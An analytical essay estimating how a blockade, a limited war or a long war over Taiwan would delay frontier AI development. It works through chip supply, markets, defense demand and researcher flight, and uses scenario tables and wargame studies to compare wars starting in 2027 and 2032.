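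RAND's estimates of military losses were less exact. It judged that in a severe war in 2015, the United States would have suffered significant losses of ships and aircraft, and China much greater ones. By 2025 the gap would have narrowed, and neither side could count on winning quickly. That makes a long war more likely, since each side might expect to do better by continuing to fight. The study also assumed that China could attack the American mainland only through cyberspace. That assumption is no longer safe, because the Pentagon now lists the conventional DF-27 missile as in service.

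RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025) sets out nine scenarios for a long war, including one in which both sides target civilian infrastructure. In a 2024 RAND study, Jacob Heim and colleagues compared ways the United States might win. They preferred stopping China's forces from taking Taiwan to hurting China until it gave up, because punishment is more likely to lead to catastrophic escalation. A president who took that advice would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centers, and Beijing might then leave American ones alone.

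### What the studies leave out about AI

None of these studies models AI labs, data centers or the stock of chips outside Taiwan. Cancian says the blockade project didn't model wider economic effects. It includes chipmaking only as a user of electricity, so it counts a fab as producing even if nobody can collect its chips.

The instructions to the players may also have made the fabs look safer than they would be in a real war. The Chinese team had to take Taiwan while minimizing losses to its own forces and damage to Taiwan's economy, and the other teams had to limit economic damage too. Real leaders who thought AI would decide the longer contest might destroy a fab to keep the enemy from having it, or accept worse peace terms to save one.

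### Five effects in three wars

The table lists the estimated size of each effect. It assumes a five-month blockade that ends in a settlement, a limited war of about a month that leaves Taiwan self-governing, and a long war that cuts off Taiwan for years.

| Effect | Blockade | Limited war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slower: about eight months of supply lost, from the first day | Slower: 83–87% of the first year's supply lost, from the first day | Slower: the same first-year loss, and 77–93% still missing in the third year |
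| Money | Slightly slower: US shares fall about 10% within days, and strong companies can borrow again within weeks | Slower: shares fall about 40% within days, and weak labs may need rescue within a year | Slower at first, perhaps faster from the third year if defense spending passes 10% of GDP |
| Military demand | Almost no effect | Slower by about 12 days, within months | Slower by up to four months, or faster by about five if the government orders better models, after a year or more |
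| People | Almost no effect | Slower by two to three months over three years if a tenth of researchers leave | Slower by eight to nine months over three years if a third leave |
| Secrecy | Almost no effect | Slightly slower, within a year | From less than half the usual progress on methods to a quarter more, after a year or more |

In a blockade or a limited war, the loss of chips would affect frontier AI development far more than anything else. Only in a long war could the other effects together become comparably large, and some of them could then speed up development.

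### A war that begins in January 2027

The milestone in this example is a model that completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. The assumptions are:

- In January 2027 the best model handles 16-hour tasks. In peacetime that length doubles every four months while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grows more slowly, the task length grows more slowly in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.
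- A year's output at the prewar rate is 100 units, which makes the stock at the start 109 units. Another 17 units of finished chips are already outside Taiwan and reach data centers in the first year.
- *Blockade:* nothing leaves Taiwan for five months, and the fabs take three more to start shipping again. Output then continues from its old level and grows 2.5-fold a year.
- *Limited war:* the fabs survive but ship nothing for 18 months, then half their old output for another 18. Supply from outside Taiwan, including those 17 units, is 22, 22 and 75 units in the first three years. After that, total output grows 2.5-fold a year again.
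- *Long war:* nothing leaves Taiwan for five years. Supply from outside Taiwan, again including the 17 units, is 22, 22, 75, 85 and 100 units.

The middle columns show how many months AI would be behind its peacetime path.

| Case | After one year | After three years | After five years | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | – | – | – | February 2028 |
| Blockade | 7 | 8 | 8 | September 2028 |
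| Limited war | 10 | 23 | 27 | January 2030 |
| Long war | 10 | 26 | 43 | December 2030 |

For the first year, a limited war lasting a month harms AI development as much as a long war, because nothing leaves Taiwan in either case. The two scenarios diverge once Taiwan's fabs restart in the limited war. If missiles had wrecked the fabs, the limited war's figures would be close to those for the long war.

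The blockade figure could easily be smaller. If the fabs ran for the first two months, as they do in the CSIS games, and the finished chips survived in storage, the delay would be about six months. But if the blockade lasted for years, the long-war figures would apply, even if few people died.

The least certain assumption is that progress slows in proportion to compute. If the recent speed-up came from something other than chips and continued, the best model could handle month-long tasks by about mid-2029, even in a long war. If chip output would have doubled only every 18 months in peacetime, a long war would put AI 37 months behind after five years instead of 43.

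A government could offset part of the delay by combining the chips of the five biggest American labs, which would put the combined project about 16 months of growth ahead of OpenAI alone. If it did this immediately, the project would be about six months ahead of OpenAI's peacetime path after one year of a long war, ten months behind after three years and 27 months behind after five. The real lead would be smaller and shorter, since different companies' chips work badly together and a takeover takes time.

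Government seizure of private data centers is the clearest way a war could bring a given AI model forward. The speedup would last less than two years, and it wouldn't apply to a blockade, since a government probably wouldn't seize data centers over a crisis that might end next month.

### The same war in 2032

If the war came five years later, there would be more plants outside Taiwan. The fabs and packaging plants planned for Arizona will be running by then if the companies keep to their schedules. Nobody knows what share of AI accelerators these and the Korean, Japanese and other American plants could make, so the table shows results for two possible shares. It assumes that these plants grow as fast as the whole industry would have in peacetime, helped by machines that toolmakers had planned to send to Taiwan. In all three rows, peacetime output doubles every 18 months and Taiwan ships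 nothing for five years.

| Start of the war and share made outside Taiwan | Behind after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, almost none | 10 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2032, a fifth | 7 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| 2032, two-fifths | 5 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Reaching a fifth would help surprisingly little, but going from a fifth to two-fifths would cut the delay after five years by a year. Washington therefore has good reason to keep paying for plants after the first few open.

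China would be better prepared too. Epoch AI expects the memory maker CXMT to more than triple the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. In a 2027 war, China could make about a million H100-equivalents a year, a little over half of them using that memory. If that part tripled and the rest stayed the same, China could make about two million a year in a war that began in 2029. But SMIC might still depend on foreign machines and photoresist, and its output could fall after the first year or two. The United States would probably gain more from the delay, because in 2027 it can package almost no accelerators without Taiwan.

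Automated research would change the answer most. With the values Whitfill and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, methods would improve about 4.6-fold in three years on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems did all the research and their numbers grew as the methods improved, the same equations give about tenfold. Models would therefore improve much faster during a war in 2032 than during one in 2027. But labs in a peaceful 2032 would have the same AI researchers and far more chips to run them on, so the delay compared with peacetime might not shrink at all. A chip cutoff would stop mattering much only if automated research could keep speeding up without new chips, and by then both governments would probably see data centers as military targets.

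The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* shows how the date of an invasion could affect the American lead. It simulates an American lab and a Chinese lab, both fictional, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. After the invasion, the American lab takes over its rivals' chips and gets 2.5 times as much compute, but the supply of new chips falls 12- to 18-fold. If China also steals a strong American model in January 2027, the American lead is three months if the invasion comes in March 2026 and eight months if it comes in November, though no invasion happened on either date.

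After the invasion, the simulated Chinese lab's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. That is far too fast, because China's domestic stock of compute would probably grow only about 1.3-fold in the first year of a cutoff. Correcting this would lengthen the American lab's lead in both war scenarios, but the lead would still be longer if the war came later.

### A settlement that gives China chips

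A blockade could end in a bargain in which Beijing lifts it, Taiwan keeps its government, and Washington loosens its export controls. If the blockade began in January 2027, a deal that summer might let Chinese companies buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips by the end of the year. China would start with about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at home and add a million of its own. Since an H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, the deal would raise China's total from 4.6 million to 7.6 million. The United States would have about 54 million by then in the blockade example, so its advantage would be about seven to one with the deal and twelve to one without it.

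American labs would still be about eight months behind their peacetime path, and some American customers would wait longer for their chips because the H200s would come from the same Taiwanese fabs. Beijing discouraged H200 purchases in 2026, but it might decide differently after a blockade showed how little memory Chinese chipmakers had.

A settlement that gave China control of Taiwan would matter far more. In a Baker Institute paper summarized in Franklin (2024), *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China*, Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson argue that if China took the island with little force, it could get close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. They call that outcome the "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms maker that Germany took over in 1939. The near-monopoly would require foreign suppliers to keep serving the fabs. Collins and Erickson expect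 that an American-led embargo would cause a chip shortage substantially worse than the one during the pandemic. Washington would then be choosing to cut off American labs to deny China the chips.

The fighting could also stop with Chinese troops still on the island. CSIS later ran games in which either side might use nuclear weapons. Five of the 15 outcomes listed by The Republic of Agora (2024), which republished the study, were ceasefires that left China with an enclave on Taiwan. TSMC makes its 3-nanometer chips in Tainan, on the southwest coast. Chinese troops nearby could keep insurers, investors and foreign engineers away for years after a ceasefire, even if the fabs still had power.

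### Rearmament after a limited war

After a war like those in the CSIS invasion games, both countries would have to rebuild their fleets. Cancian expects American losses to damage the US position for many years and thinks China's failure might destabilize Communist Party rule. Collins and Erickson expect the rivalry to intensify if China wins. Either result would give both governments reasons to prepare for another war.

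The Korean War is the best precedent for how a limited war affects the defense budget. American defense spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to 14% in 1953, and it stayed at 9% or more for the rest of the decade. If a war over Taiwan raised spending to 6% of GDP, as in Ronald Reagan's buildup, the Pentagon would have about $2 trillion a year. AI and command systems now get 4% of the Pentagon's budget. At that share they would get $80 billion, less than a tenth of what the four big companies expect to invest in 2027. Most of the rest would go to ships, missiles and aircraft, which need few advanced chips.

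Spending on American chip plants would help AI more. After losing its chip supply, the government would find it easier to pay for packaging lines and to guarantee fab owners against losses if Taiwanese supply returned. Congress might never have approved either without a war. If enough plants opened, American chip output might eventually exceed what it would have been in peacetime, but only after years of shortage.

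Rearmament has sped up computing before. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of computers that tracked aircraft by radar. IBM built the machines, which gave it early experience in mass-producing fast magnetic memory. The first SAGE center opened in 1958, five years after the Korean armistice.
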